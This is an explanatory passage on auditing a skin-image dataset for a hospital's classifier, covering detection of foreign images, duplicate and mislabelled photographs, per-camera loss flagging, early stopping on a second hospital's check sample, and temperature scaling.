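Checking for foreign images comes before correcting labels, because none of the ten labels is right for them. The search for them can ignore labels, so wrong labels cannot mislead it. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, train a network on the images alone and then look for images that it places far from all the others. After they added X-ray scans to a set of skin photographs, the search ranked every scan as more unusual than the skin images, but its AUROC for badly blurred photographs was only 86.8%. Photographs of scabies would probably be harder still to find. Gröger and colleagues warn that the search also finds unusual images that belong in the data, so a dermatologist should decide what to remove.

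The same representations reveal duplicates, which can hide wrong labels. If two copies of a melanoma image are both labelled "atypical mole", a model trained on one copy will predict the same wrong label for the other, making that label look correct. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) removed near-exact duplicates first, then whole groups of duplicates whose labels disagreed, and finally erroneous images. Hospital A should send the disagreeing groups to a dermatologist instead of removing them, because they point directly to wrong labels. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning skin image datasets, also has separate annotator questions for off-topic images, duplicates and wrong labels.

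Correcting labels one camera at a time prevents the mistake that UNICON made on VLCS. If the hospital flags the 800 photographs with the highest losses, 400 of them might come from the scanner, although only about 80 scanner photographs have wrong labels. Dermatologists would waste time checking at least 320 correct labels, and automatic relabelling could make some of them wrong. Flagging the 8% of each camera's photographs with the highest losses avoids this if the cameras have similar rates of wrong labels, which the check sample can roughly confirm.

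The engineer should use half of hospital B's check sample to decide when to stop training. If accuracy keeps rising on hospital A's photographs while it falls on hospital B's, the network may be memorising the remaining wrong labels, and an earlier version is better. Sanyal and colleagues compared finished networks rather than stages of one network, so applying their result here is an inference. Co-teaching is a poor choice here because it can lose rare diagnoses and weaken outlier detection.

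The detector should be tested on foreign images taken with the scanner, because with old-camera photographs of scabies we could not tell whether it was reacting to the disease or to the camera. Hospital B's 400 photographs may contain only about a dozen foreign ones, so the hospital should collect more. If hospital A uses outlier exposure, which trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on foreign images, those images should have the same mix of cameras as the ordinary ones. Otherwise the network could learn to give low-confidence predictions on scanner images in general.

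Temperature scaling is the last step, and the detector should keep using the unscaled scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that fitting the temperature on correctly labelled validation images worsened outlier detection by softmax confidence. Any later retraining, even to fix a handful of labels, changes the scores, so the hospital has to set the threshold and the temperature again.
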